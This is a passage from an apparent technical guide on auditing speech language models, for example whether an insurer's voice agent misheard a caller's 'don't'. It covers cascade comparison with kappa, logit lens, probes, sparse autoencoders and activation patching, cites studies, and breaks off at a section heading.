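The comparison is fair only if both systems use the same language model, because otherwise a difference in reasoning can look like a difference in hearing. Billa's matched cascades, which used Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, avoid this problem. Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

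$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of examples on which the systems agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two systems sort news stories into four equally common topics, they should agree on about 25% by chance. If they agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.93.

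Ultravox and its matched cascade had a kappa of 0.93 on news topics and 0.78 on commonsense questions. Using a cascade with a different language model lowered the commonsense figure to 0.65, so the matching matters. Kappa was 0.75 for judging whether a text was positive or negative. With two equally common answers, chance agreement is 50%, so the systems disagreed on about one example in eight. For the cancelled-policy call, this sentiment result is more relevant than the news result, because a single "don't" can reverse the answer.

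Two systems can agree because both are right, so Billa also examined their mistakes. When Ultravox and its cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong topics. But the transcript was correct for most of these errors, so they mainly show that the systems shared a language model. They are weaker evidence that the two would mishear the same words.

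Qwen2-Audio behaved less like its cascade, with a kappa that ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on the same three tasks and was lowest for sentiment. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for one end-to-end model applies to another.

Noise can also separate two systems that do similarly well on clean audio. Billa added a babble of other voices at 0 dB, as loud as the speaker. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on sentiment fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, while the strongest cascade lost only 2.6 points. Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade to 5.6 points behind, so the two must have disagreed on at least 5.6% of the noisy examples.

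Billa's study is a single-author preprint, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Its news, commonsense and sentiment tests used synthetic speech, and none of its tasks involved a conversation or a tool call. The method is more useful to a firm today than the exact figures.

Most customers of closed services can't build a matched cascade because they can't get the underlying language model separately. If the service accepts text, they can send it both the audio and a recogniser's transcript, then compare the answers. Tam and Chen did this with GPT-4o-mini-audio, which recommended surgery in 19.4% of cases from the transcripts but only 5.3% from the audio. When the model had to diagnose the patient first, the rates were much closer, at 11.2% and 12.4%. Decisions about individual patients can differ even when the overall rates are similar, so a firm should compare the answers case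 by case and calculate kappa.

### From average agreement to one disputed call

If kappa is high on recordings of the insurer's own calls, the insurer can reasonably use a cascade's transcripts to study its agent's average behaviour, for example to estimate which kinds of request most often go wrong. This holds only for the model version, task and noise level the insurer tested.

Average agreement is much less useful in a dispute. Suppose the insurer's agent and a matched cascade agree on 98% of cancellation calls. The insurer runs the recording of the cancelled-policy call through the cascade, which transcribes the "don't" and keeps the policy. The agent cancelled it, so this call is among the 2% on which the systems disagree, and the high average doesn't explain why. If the cascade instead transcribes the "don't" but still cancels, a bad decision by the agent becomes a more likely explanation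 because the systems share a language model, though the agent could still have misheard the caller.

The insurer could learn more by giving the agent four versions of the caller's sentence: the original recording, a copy without the "don't", a copy with a louder "don't", and the full sentence as text. If the agent often cancels after the original but keeps the policy when the "don't" is louder or in text, it probably has trouble hearing the word. If it often cancels after all four, a bad decision is more likely than a mishearing.

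The agent may also follow the policy every time it receives the original recording. In that case, the failure could be rare or depend on something the test left out, such as an earlier part of the call. A mistake that occurs in 2% of runs has a 36% chance of never appearing in 50 runs, and about a 5% chance in 150.

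## Reading words and speaker traits from hidden states

An investigator with access to a model's hidden states can search them for the caller's words, accent or mood. A careful search can show that a piece of information was present at a particular layer, but not whether it affected the model's decision. It also can't produce a reliable transcript of what the model heard.

An insurer that runs an open model can recompute the hidden states itself, but a customer of a closed service would have to ask the vendor for them.

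### Three ways to read a state

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. The investigator takes the state $h_i^{(\ell)}$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, rescales it as the model would at the end, and multiplies it by the model's output matrix $W$:

$$p_i^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and this multiplication gives "don't" a score of 2, "want" a score of 1 and "policy" a score of 0. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, so "don't" is the most probable word at this layer. The logit lens needs no training, but it reveals only information already in a form the output step can use.

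Similarity retrieval compares a speech state with the states the same model computes when it reads text. The investigator runs the model on many written sentences that contain "don't", averages the states for that word at one layer, and does the same for other words. The best candidate is the word $w$ whose average $t_w$ points most nearly in the same direction as the speech state $h$:

$$\cos(h,t_w)=\frac{h\cdot t_w}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert t_w\rVert}$$

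Real states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the speech state is (3, 4), the average for "don't" is (4, 3) and the average for "want" is (5, 0). The speech state's cosine similarity is 0.96 with "don't" and 0.6 with "want", so "don't" ranks first.

A linear probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples. The investigator collects states from recordings with known wording and fits a matrix $A$ and offsets $b$ that predict the right label, leaving the speech model itself unchanged:

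$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

For a yes-or-no question, this reduces to a single weighted sum. If the learned weights are 1 and −0.5, with no offset, the state (3, 4) scores 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability that the caller said "don't". A probe can find information that the logit lens misses, but some of its success may come from its own training.

### Words in models that never learned to transcribe

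Sternberg and colleagues used all three methods on models trained on a mixture of speech and text. Some training sentences switch between the two, so a model might read "the monkey climbed", receive the next words as sound tokens, and then read "tree". The developers used transcripts to find where each word began and ended, but they never trained the models to transcribe speech.

Spoken words still appeared as text in the middle layers of the network. In the main model, which builds on Meta's Llama 3.2, the logit lens favoured sound tokens in the first two or three layers, then text tokens until about layer 25, and sound tokens again at the end. Sternberg and colleagues tested the model on 282 short synthesised prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and on 2,100 recordings of natural speech. They counted a word as recovered if it ranked among the top ten candidates in any layer, at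 any position within the word.

| Method | Synthesised prompts | Natural speech |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9% | 71.7% |
| Similarity retrieval | 68.1% | 40.3% |
| Linear probe | 87.7% | 89.4% |

The probe probably did best because it was trained on five million labelled positions in recorded speech, while the logit lens had no training.

Some readings were wrong. When a synthesised voice said "lime", the logit lens first showed "lie" and then "line". For "Pakistan", it started with "pack". Partial words are unsurprising while the model has received only part of the sound, but "line" is a different word. If the model's answer depended on the same error, this would be the kind of mishearing an auditor hopes to find. But the model may have represented "lime" correctly in a form that the logit lens decoded incorrectly.

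An auditor can't assume that the logit lens works on every speech model. Sternberg and colleagues trained versions of the Llama model with different amounts of interleaved data, meaning sentences that switch between speech and text. The logit lens recovered about 49% of words when this data made up one third or two thirds of the training tokens, but only 2.66% when it made up five sixths. They suggest that too much interleaving may leave a model with too little unmixed speech and text to learn from. They used only the logit lens for this comparison, so the hidden states may still have contained the words in another form. Before relying on any of these methods, an auditor should test it on the exact model that handled the call.

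### Why a hit is not a transcript

Sternberg and colleagues knew which word the voice had said and checked whether it appeared among the candidates. An auditor trying to find out which word the model recognized can't start from a known answer and must choose from all the candidates. A typical word in the tests covered six sound tokens, and the model has 28 layers, so listing ten candidates for each token at each layer gives 1,680 entries, many of them repeats. If the voice said "lime", but "line" ranked first everywhere and "lime" ranked sixth once, the researchers' rule would count "lime" as recovered, while anyone reading the top-ranked candidates would write "line".

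Stricter rules give much lower figures. Recovery by logit lens fell from about 62% to 33.9% when the researchers looked only at the last sound token of each word, and to 37.2% when they allowed any position and layer but accepted only the top candidate. Even the second rule counts a word as recovered if it ranks first at just one of the 168 points.

Because the search has so many chances to find a match, it also finds words that nobody said. The researchers searched the same states for unspoken words that were about as common as the spoken ones. On the synthesised prompts, similarity retrieval "found" these words 14.8% of the time and the probe 9.3% of the time. A search this loose could still find the "don't" even if a model had missed it completely.

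Unspoken words can also appear in the hidden states because the model predicts what comes next. For the prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the logit lens showed "London", which the voice never said. On natural speech, the probe recovered the next word 57.4% of the time. If a caller says "I don't want to", the word "cancel" may therefore be in the hidden states before she says it, and an investigator could mistake the model's prediction for something it had heard.

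Text decoded from a middle layer can be fluent but have little to do with the audio. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) passed states from intermediate layers of an audio encoder straight to the part of the model that writes text. In one recording, the speaker began "Yes, I need repose" and went on to describe a troubling day. From layer 26 of 32, Whisper wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Qwen2-Audio produced "Kids are talking by the door" from at least one layer in 390 of 400 recordings of English, Spanish and Chinese speech. Glazer and colleagues think the model memorised this sentence in training. A vendor that offers to decode its model's hidden states into text should therefore publish an error rate for that text.

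An auditor can avoid most of these problems by searching for one particular word under a rule fixed in advance. To search for "don't", the auditor would choose the layer, position and threshold on one set of recordings, then use new recordings to measure how often the rule detects the word when the speaker said it and when she didn't. The rule should cover the whole word. Sternberg and colleagues scored only the first token of each word, but some models split "don't" into "don" and "'t", so this method could miss the "'t" that carries the negation.

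### Probes for speaker traits and bad transcripts

Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on Whisper and Qwen2-Audio. The two models share an audio encoder, so the results for speaker traits apply to both. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

| What the probe had to tell apart | Model | Recordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female speakers | Shared encoder | 2,000 for training, 500 for testing | 94.6% |
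| Four English accents | Shared encoder | 2,400 for training, 337 for testing | 97.0% |
| Perfect and very bad transcripts (LibriSpeech) | Whisper | 350 to 400 in total | 93.4% |
| Perfect and very bad transcripts (LibriSpeech) | Qwen2-Audio | 350 to 400 in total | 70.2% |
| Speech and other sounds | Whisper | 800 in total | 100% |

When the researchers asked Qwen2-Audio for the speaker's sex, it answered correctly only 87.8% of the time. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the model "knows more than it explicitly shows". They may be right, but the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled examples of this one task, while the model had to answer a general question without such training. Still, a lender's model could fail to name an applicant's accent even though its hidden states carry plenty of information about it.

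The paper's main text gives an accent accuracy of 97.0% at layer 22, but its appendix gives 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25. Accuracy would have to rise 18 points in two layers and then lose most of that gain in the next three, which seems unlikely. The appendix figures for individual accents are all even percentages, which would fit 50 test recordings for each accent instead of the 337 in the main text, so the two sets of results may come from different tests. Roughly 80% is the safer estimate. The task was to distinguish New Zealand, Welsh Valleys, South African and Indian accents, and a lender's applicants may have accents that are much more alike.

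The test for bad transcripts was also easier than the real problem. Glazer and colleagues compared error-free transcripts with the worst ones they could find and left out everything in between. A transcript that drops one "don't" from a ten-word sentence has a word error rate of only 10%, so it would look much more like the good group. The paper describes 400 recordings, although its groups of 150 and 200 add up to 350, and it set aside 30% for testing. With little more than 100 test recordings, chance could move the result by about 5 points in either direction. Results also differed on another collection, Common Voice, where the probe scored 88.1% for Whisper and 83.6% for Qwen2-Audio.

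All these figures are slightly too high because each is the best score from many layers. If a researcher tries 32 layers on a small test set and reports the highest score, some of that score will be luck. A firm should choose the layer on one set of recordings and report the accuracy on another.

The probe's perfect score in distinguishing speech from other sounds may have the most immediate use. Glazer and colleagues concentrated on recordings without speech that Whisper had nevertheless turned into coherent words, and the probe could detect the absence of speech from Whisper's hidden states. A firm that uses Whisper to make a separate ASR transcript could run such a probe on every call and flag sentences that Whisper had probably invented.

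### How often an alarm is right

A probe can be highly accurate and still be wrong about most of the calls it flags. Suppose a firm uses a probe that is 93.4% accurate on both good and bad transcripts, and 2% of its calls have bad transcripts. Out of 10,000 calls, 200 are bad, and the probe flags about 187 of them. It also flags 6.6% of the 9,800 good calls, which is about 647 false alarms. The chance that a flagged call is really bad is

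$$\frac{0.934\times0.02}{0.934\times0.02+0.066\times0.98}\approx 0.22$$

Only about 22% of the alarms are correct. At the 70.2% accuracy Glazer and colleagues found for Qwen2-Audio on LibriSpeech, the figure would be under 5%.

With the better probe, the firm's staff could still find 187 of the 200 bad calls by listening to about 834 flagged calls instead of 10,000. Only about one in 700 unflagged calls would be bad. But the firm shouldn't tell a customer, a court or a regulator that a transcript was wrong just because the probe flagged it.

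The share of correct alarms also depends on which calls the firm checks. If it checks only complaint calls and half of them have bad transcripts, 93.4% of the alarms will be correct, provided the probe works as well on those calls as on others. The court therefore needs an expert to report this share as well as the probe's accuracy.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Researchers have long worried that a probe's accuracy may reflect what the probe learned in training more than what the model represents. A probe has a separate weight for every number in the state, so it can memorise a small training set. At several layers, Glazer and colleagues' probe for bad transcripts classified all its training recordings correctly, which is easy when there are more weights than recordings. Testing on new recordings helps, but a probe can still exploit words or voices that appear in both the training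 and test recordings. For example, a probe meant to detect nouns could learn to recognise "policy" and "premium" even if the states contained nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a task that it can solve only by memorising. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) gives a simple case. The real task is to sort words into 17 grammatical classes. For the control task, the researchers give each word one of 17 labels at random, so that "policy" might always be class 4 and "cancel" always class 11. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

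$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while a simpler probe scores 95% and 60%. The simpler probe is better evidence because its selectivity is 35 points instead of 5. Hewitt and Liang found that accuracy alone could be badly misleading. A probe on one layer of ELMo, an early text model, identified parts of speech about as accurately as a probe on random representations, but the ELMo probe was much more selective.

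*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example of a clear pass, though in small models trained on artificial sequences instead of speech. On a task with two equally likely answers, probes scored nearly 100% when trained on the real labels and between 49.8% and 50.2% when trained on shuffled ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents control tasks as the answer to this objection. It adds that low selectivity is inconclusive, since the information may be in the states even if the probe could score well without it.

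Control tasks have problems of their own. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends partly on the model's representations, although the method assumes that it depends only on the probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that control tasks suit properties of individual words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Accent and sex pose a similar difficulty because they are properties of the speaker rather than of individual words. One reasonable adaptation would be to give each speaker a random accent label. If a probe can predict these labels on new recordings of the same speakers, it is recognising individual voices, and the lender needs to test its real accent probe on speakers who were not in the probe's training data.

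Some information is in the sound before a model learns anything. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, checked for this by running the same probes on untrained networks. They synthesised 116,300 pairs of sentences that differed in one word or word ending, such as "The hospital appreciates Claire" and "The hospitals appreciates Claire", and tested 16 speech models. They then adjusted each accuracy for the result from the untrained network:

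$$\text{score}=\text{Acc}_{\text{trained}}\times\left(1+\frac{0.5-\text{Acc}_{\text{untrained}}}{0.5}\right)$$

If a probe scores 90% on the trained model and 60% on the untrained one, the adjusted score is 72%. In some of the models, the grammatical difference was easiest to detect 500 milliseconds before the critical word began. These models process a whole recording at once, so information about a later word can reach earlier positions. An investigator therefore can't tell from a reading's position when such a model detected something.

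An insurer could build a probe for "don't" from similar pairs, such as "I don't want to cancel" and "I do want to cancel". If the second sentence were "I want to cancel", the probe might only be detecting sentence length. The insurer should also train and test the probe on different speakers, and run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. Glazer and colleagues report no control task for their probes, so their figures are promising but not settled.

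### Traits that appear and then fade

A speaker trait may be readable in a model's middle layers but not in its final ones. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to three open models that take in audio and write text. They gave each model a clip and a prompt such as "The speaker's emotion is", then checked at every layer whether the correct label was more probable than the other possible labels. They used 500 clips for each of four attributes: the speaker's sex, the language, the emotion and the animal making a sound.

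The correct label generally became easier to read in deeper layers when a model answered correctly, but when it answered wrongly, that label was most readable at some earlier layer and then became harder to read. If the same happened to the negation in the cancelled-policy call, a probe at one layer could detect the "don't" and a probe ten layers later could miss it. An investigator should therefore test every layer and pay most attention to those where the model computes its reply.

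Part of this pattern follows from how Yang and colleagues sorted the clips. They counted an answer as wrong if the correct label didn't come first at the last layer, so the score for wrong answers has to end at zero. Random guesses at earlier layers would sometimes be correct, which would also look like information that faded. A further test gives better evidence that some of the information was real. The researchers took the state from the layer where the correct label was most readable in wrong answers and added it back five layers later. This raised the accuracy of one model, DeSTA2, on animal sounds by 16.3% relative to its original score, which was very low.

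Yang and colleagues also found that the models seldom gathered all the information about a trait at the word that named it, such as "emotion". Accuracy usually fell when the researchers stopped the final position from drawing on the audio directly, so the models were still using the audio when they answered. An investigator who reads only the hidden states for written words could miss what the model took from the audio.

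These prompts name the trait the model should look for. In a loan interview, nobody asks the model to complete "The speaker's accent is", and adding that sentence afterwards would change the hidden states. A lender that wants to know what the hidden states contained during an interview should rerun the interview exactly as it took place and apply its probes to that run.

### Searching without a hypothesis

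A probe can find only what the investigator has thought to look for. A lender might test for accent and sex and never consider that its model responds to a cough or a slow way of speaking. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to search more widely. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few active entries in a long list of features. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which looks for age, sex and accent in compressed speech, uses a common version:

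$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b),k\big),\qquad \tilde h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

The first matrix gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. If the scores are 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 and $k$ is 2, only the first two features stay active. The second matrix then rebuilds the state from the active features. The features have no labels, so someone has to work out what each one stands for. *AR&D* (2026) does this for models that combine audio with a language model by finding the clips that activate a feature most strongly, captioning them and summarising the captions.

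The labels are much less reliable for sound than for text. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a feature's label could predict which new examples would activate it. The score is the chance that the label ranks an example that activates the feature above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Labels for text features scored 0.921, labels for audio features 0.653, and labels for features that respond to both 0.558. The audio features included some for laughter, stuttering, breaths and accent cues, which a lender would want to know about. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly notes that audio models can't yet describe such features as dependably as language models describe text features.

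The features can also change from one training run to the next. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper and of HuBERT, another speech model. Just over half the features stayed the same when they repeated the training from a different random start. Two experts who each train their own autoencoder could therefore list considerably different features for the same call. Aparin and colleagues also had to remove 19% to 27% of the features to erase a concept, so an auditor shouldn't expect to find a single "negation" feature that is either on or off. For now, a sparse autoencoder is a good source of hypotheses, which the firm can then test with paired recordings.

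### Presence and use

If a lender's probe identifies applicants' accents 97% of the time, the lender has learned that the information reached the model, but not that accent changed a recommendation. Billa found, for example, that Ultravox still encoded pitch but made little use of it.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measured how much of a hidden state a property accounts for. Their encoding probe works in the opposite direction from an ordinary probe. It starts with known facts about the audio, such as the speaker, the speech sounds, the pitch and the words, and uses them to predict the hidden state. The researchers then leave out one kind of fact and measure how much worse the prediction gets. If UV is the share of the variation that the prediction fails to explain, the contribution of speaker identity is

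$$\mathrm{UV}(\text{all facts except the speaker})-\mathrm{UV}(\text{all facts})$$

Suppose a prediction that uses all the facts leaves 60% of the variation unexplained. If omitting the speaker raises that to 61%, and omitting the speech sounds instead raises it to 68%, then the speaker contributes 1 percentage point and the speech sounds contribute 8.

High probe accuracy is a poor guide to how much of a hidden state a trait takes up. Shen and colleagues tested versions of wav2vec2, an older speech model that doesn't hold conversations. At the best layers of the basic version, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%, averaged over the classes. Yet the speaker contributed less to the states than either the speech sounds or acoustic details such as pitch. The speaker's contribution was even smaller in a version trained for speech recognition.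 In a version trained to identify speakers, the upper layers encoded almost nothing but the speaker.

The size of a contribution depends partly on how many numbers describe each property. When the researchers cut their description of word meaning from 100 numbers to 25, its measured contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. A small contribution also doesn't prove a small effect, because a model's decision may depend heavily on a minor part of the state. The difference between "do" and "don't" is probably one such part. Shen and colleagues say that their method shows associations, not causes, and Sternberg and colleagues give the same caution about the words they recovered.

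In the cancelled-policy call, finding the "don't" with a well-tested probe in the layers where the model computed its reply would be good evidence against a mishearing. It wouldn't show why the model cancelled, or whether the word influenced the reply. If the probe didn't find the "don't", the insurer should first check how often it misses the word in calls where the agent correctly kept the policy. A miss in this call would be weak evidence of a mishearing if the probe misses the word in 30% of those calls, but much stronger evidence if it does so in only 1%.

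## Altering hidden states to test what the model used

An investigator can test whether the "don't" affected the reply by changing the model's hidden states while it runs and checking whether the answer changes. Such experiments on open models suggest that a speech model can encode a word or a tone of voice without using it in its answer. They also show that an intervention can easily damage the model, and that the effects of this damage can be mistaken for a finding.

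### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. The insurer could record the same speaker saying "I don't want to cancel the policy ending one-five" and "I do want to cancel the policy ending one-five". The "do" keeps the recordings at about the same length, so positions in the two runs roughly correspond. The test then takes three runs:

1. The model processes the "don't" recording and keeps the policy. The insurer's software saves the hidden states from this source run.
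2. The model processes the "do" recording and cancels. This is the target run.
3. The model processes the "do" recording again, but at one layer and position the software swaps in the state from the source run. The model computes everything that follows from the changed state.

If the agent now keeps the policy, the copied state was enough to carry the negation into the decision. If it still cancels, that state alone wasn't enough, and the insurer tries other layers and positions. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, gives a text example. Copying a state from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" may change the answer from Rome to Paris.

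A patch can also move the model part of the way without changing the action. Investigators therefore often measure how much of the difference between the two runs it restores:

$$R=\frac{P_{\text{patched}}-P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{source}}-P_{\text{target}}}$$

Suppose the probability of keeping the policy is 95% in the source run, 5% in the target run and 77% in the patched run. The patch raised the probability by 72 of a possible 90 percentage points, restoring 80% of the difference between the source and target runs.

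The cancelled-policy call is harder to test because the agent cancelled even though the caller said "don't". Copying states between her recording and a "do" version would probably change little, since both runs end in a cancellation. The insurer needs a version of the same sentence that leads the agent to keep the policy, such as a copy with a louder "don't". If copying states from that version into the original run makes the agent keep the policy, the insurer has found a place in the model where a clearer "don't" changes the outcome. It still has to check with a probe whether the original states already contained the word. If they did, the agent probably gave it too little weight, and if they didn't, a mishearing is more likely.

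### Ablation and concept erasure

Ablation removes a component's contribution. For example, the investigator might set the output of one attention head (a part of a layer that draws information from other positions) to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the agent then stops making a mistake, that head probably contributed to the mistake.

Concept erasure removes only the part of a hidden state that predicts some property. In the simplest case, a single direction $u$ of length 1 separates "do" from "don't", and the investigator subtracts whatever the state $h$ contains along it:

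$$h'=h-(u\cdot h)\,u$$

If the state is (3, 4) and the direction that carried the negation is (1, 0), removing the state's component along that direction leaves (0, 4).

Patching tests whether a hidden state is enough to produce an answer, while ablation and erasure test whether what they remove is necessary for it. A model may hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy may not change its answer.

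### When context overrides the sound

Glazer and colleagues used patching to study a kind of mishearing that could easily affect a voice agent. They synthesised 700 sentences containing a word that was unlikely in context but sounded like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 sentences, and Qwen2-Audio did so in 251.

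The researchers then went through the components of both models and mixed in states from a run on white noise. This disruption made many transcripts more accurate:

| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before patching | 153 | 251 |
| Errors corrected | 136 | 176 |
| Corrected by patching the encoder | 130 | 171 |
| Corrected by patching the decoder | 126 | 147 |

If disrupting the encoder makes the model transcribe the word that was spoken instead of the one the context suggests, the encoder must have been favoring the suggested word. Engineers usually assume, though, that the encoder handles sound and the decoder, which writes the text, handles context. An insurer's voice agent that mostly handles calls from people who want to cancel could similarly turn a faint "I don't want to" into a cancellation request, and its later layers might then never receive a usable "don't".

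These results don't identify a single cause. If the totals count every sentence that either kind of patch corrected, both kinds worked on 120 of Whisper's 136 corrected sentences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a successful patch doesn't prove the patched state was the only cause, and that a failed patch doesn't prove the state was irrelevant. There were also many components to try, so some patches may have worked by chance. An auditor would want to know how often the same patches spoil words the model had got right.

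Glazer and colleagues had more success locating the cause of Whisper's repetition loops. If a speaker says "hey" ten times, Whisper may write it hundreds of times. On 102 English and Japanese recordings prone to this fault, they altered three kinds of component in each of the decoder's 32 layers. Only altering cross-attention, which draws on the encoded audio, made a measurable difference. Patching it in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and patching it in layer 18 stopped another 13%. Patching just one of the decoder's 640 heads, in layer 18, suppressed 78.1% of the repetition. A firm that makes separate ASR transcripts with Whisper could monitor that head, but loops are also easy to spot in the text. A missing "don't" is much harder to notice, and nobody has traced that kind of error to a single head.

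### A spoken negation against a written one

In the published experiment closest to the cancelled-policy call, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (*Who Wins the Conflict?*, 2026) gave Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox a spoken sentence and a written one that contradicted it. In one set, the voice might say "My attorney didn't recommend" something while the text read "My attorney recommended" it, or the other way round. The model then had to choose between an answer supported by the audio and one supported by the text.

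The models tended to follow the text. On the sentences with a negation, Qwen2-Audio followed the audio 40% of the time and Ultravox only 22%. To find out why, the researchers estimated which components mattered most for the written sentences, then replaced the activity of those components at the text positions with its average. After this change, Qwen2-Audio followed the audio 67% of the time and Ultravox 81%. The spoken negation must often have been available in the models even when their answers contradicted it.

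Cho and colleagues conclude that the text pathway actively suppresses the audio. This test doesn't establish that, because a model that has lost most of the written evidence would rely more on the spoken evidence even if neither had suppressed the other. The reverse ablation, which removed the audio components, gave mixed results on negation. Ultravox's rate of following the audio fell from 22% to 6%, as expected, but Qwen2-Audio's rose slightly, from 40% to 45%. The researchers may not have identified the components that Qwen2-Audio needed for spoken negation.

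The experiment still matters for a voice agent because it receives text from its instructions, customer records and sometimes a transcript. If a note on the account read "customer called to cancel", the agent might follow the note instead of the caller's "don't". The insurer could test this by removing the note and repeating the call, with no need to alter hidden states. If the agent then kept the policy, the note had influenced the decision.

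The same ablation wouldn't work as a repair, because it removed up to a fifth of the components and the researchers consider such deletions generally unsuitable for generating open-ended text. Instead, they copied late-layer audio states into earlier layers, which raised the average rate of following the audio from 35% to 46% across four kinds of contradiction and eight languages.

### Where the audio enters the answer

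An insurer that patches the wrong layer could conclude that the audio had no effect. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (Chen, Huang and Lee, March 2026) measured where five models combine sound and text. It tested two versions of DeSTA, two Qwen audio models and Voxtral on identifying the animal, the emotion, the speaker's sex or the language in a recording.

The researchers ran each model on the real recording and again on silence. They copied hidden states for the written prompt from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and calculated the recovery rate $R$. In the DeSTA models, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15. In the Qwen models, it stayed near zero through the early layers and rose sharply between about layers 18 and 31. Voxtral's recovery peaked earlier than either family's for emotion and the speaker's sex.

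When the researchers copied one position at a time, copying the last position before the answer did the most to restore the answer. Some of this effect is unavoidable because the model computes its next word from that position's final state, so copying that state must restore the answer completely. The useful finding is how early in the network the recovery begins. Some models also showed an effect at the words listing the possible answers, such as "male, female", which suggests these words prompt the model to look for the matching sound.

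The results suggest which layers and positions the insurer could try altering first. They don't explain errors, because the researchers excluded every recording that the model had classified wrongly. The researchers also tested broad properties of the sound, and a model might handle a single spoken word differently.

Mechanisms that researchers have found with text may not carry over to speech. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, examined this in May 2026 with SpiritLM, a model that handles both. They gave it factual prompts such as "The capital of Italy is", written or in a synthesised voice, and added noise to the model's representation of the subject, here "Italy". They then restored one component at a time and measured the indirect effect on the correct answer:

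$$\text{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{noisy}}$$

If the noise cut the probability of "Rome" to 10% and restoring one component raised it to 35%, that component's indirect effect would be 25 percentage points.

Averaged over 754 prompts, the written versions gave almost the same pattern as the text model SpiritLM is built on, with strong effects around the subject. With speech, the effects were much weaker and more spread out. The model may retrieve facts less well from speech, but the method could also have contributed. A spoken word covers several sound tokens, so restoring a single position may restore only part of the word. The synthesised speech was also imperfect, since a small recogniser transcribed it with a word error rate of 19%, partly because of unusual names. A vendor that has traced its model's decisions on written prompts should therefore repeat the work with audio before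 making claims about calls.

### Tone that a model represents but barely uses

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tried to separate three explanations for a speech model's mistakes about tone of voice. The model may have lost the tone before it reached the language model, represented the wrong tone, or represented the right one but given it too little weight in the answer. The first two roughly correspond to mishearing and the third to a bad decision.

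The researchers tested four open models on recordings of the same or nearly the same words, spoken as a question or a statement, or with different emotions. The third explanation fitted best in seven of 11 combinations of model and test. In the most extreme case, a probe could perfectly separate DeSTA2.5's hidden states for questions and statements, but the model called every recording a statement unless the written prompt indicated the intonation.

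The researchers then patched the state at the position where the model was about to answer, using pairs of recordings with opposite emotions. They tested four models, two pairs of emotions and both directions of copying, and all 16 average shifts went the way they had predicted. For Phi-4-multimodal, the weakest shift multiplied the odds of the copied emotion by about 1.5. The largest shift in any model multiplied the odds by about 180.

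The researchers patched late layers, where a state is already close to an answer, which makes the direction of these shifts less surprising. On this set of recordings, emotion was easiest to read from the last of DeSTA2.5's 32 layers. Copying a state from another recording into that layer also copies most of that recording's answer.

In a related test, the researchers pushed the states towards an emotion instead of copying them. Qwen2.5-Omni had recognised 36.6% of the angry recordings in one collection, and a strong enough push raised this to 100%. But strong pushes also made some models give the target answer for recordings of the opposite kind, so Peng and Nuchged describe the effect as a bias towards one answer. An insurer could run into the same problem when testing whether its agent used the word "don't". If it pushed the agent's states towards "keep the policy" and the agent kept the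 policy, that would be weak evidence unless the agent, under the same push, still cancelled for callers who wanted to cancel.

A lender that suspects its model of responding to accents could use this kind of experiment to check. It would record the same loan interview in two accents, run the model on both recordings, and copy hidden states from one run into the other. If the recommendation changed when the copied states differed only in accent, the accent could influence the decision. As with paired recordings, the lender would need several speakers for each accent.

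### Billa's two tests of internal text

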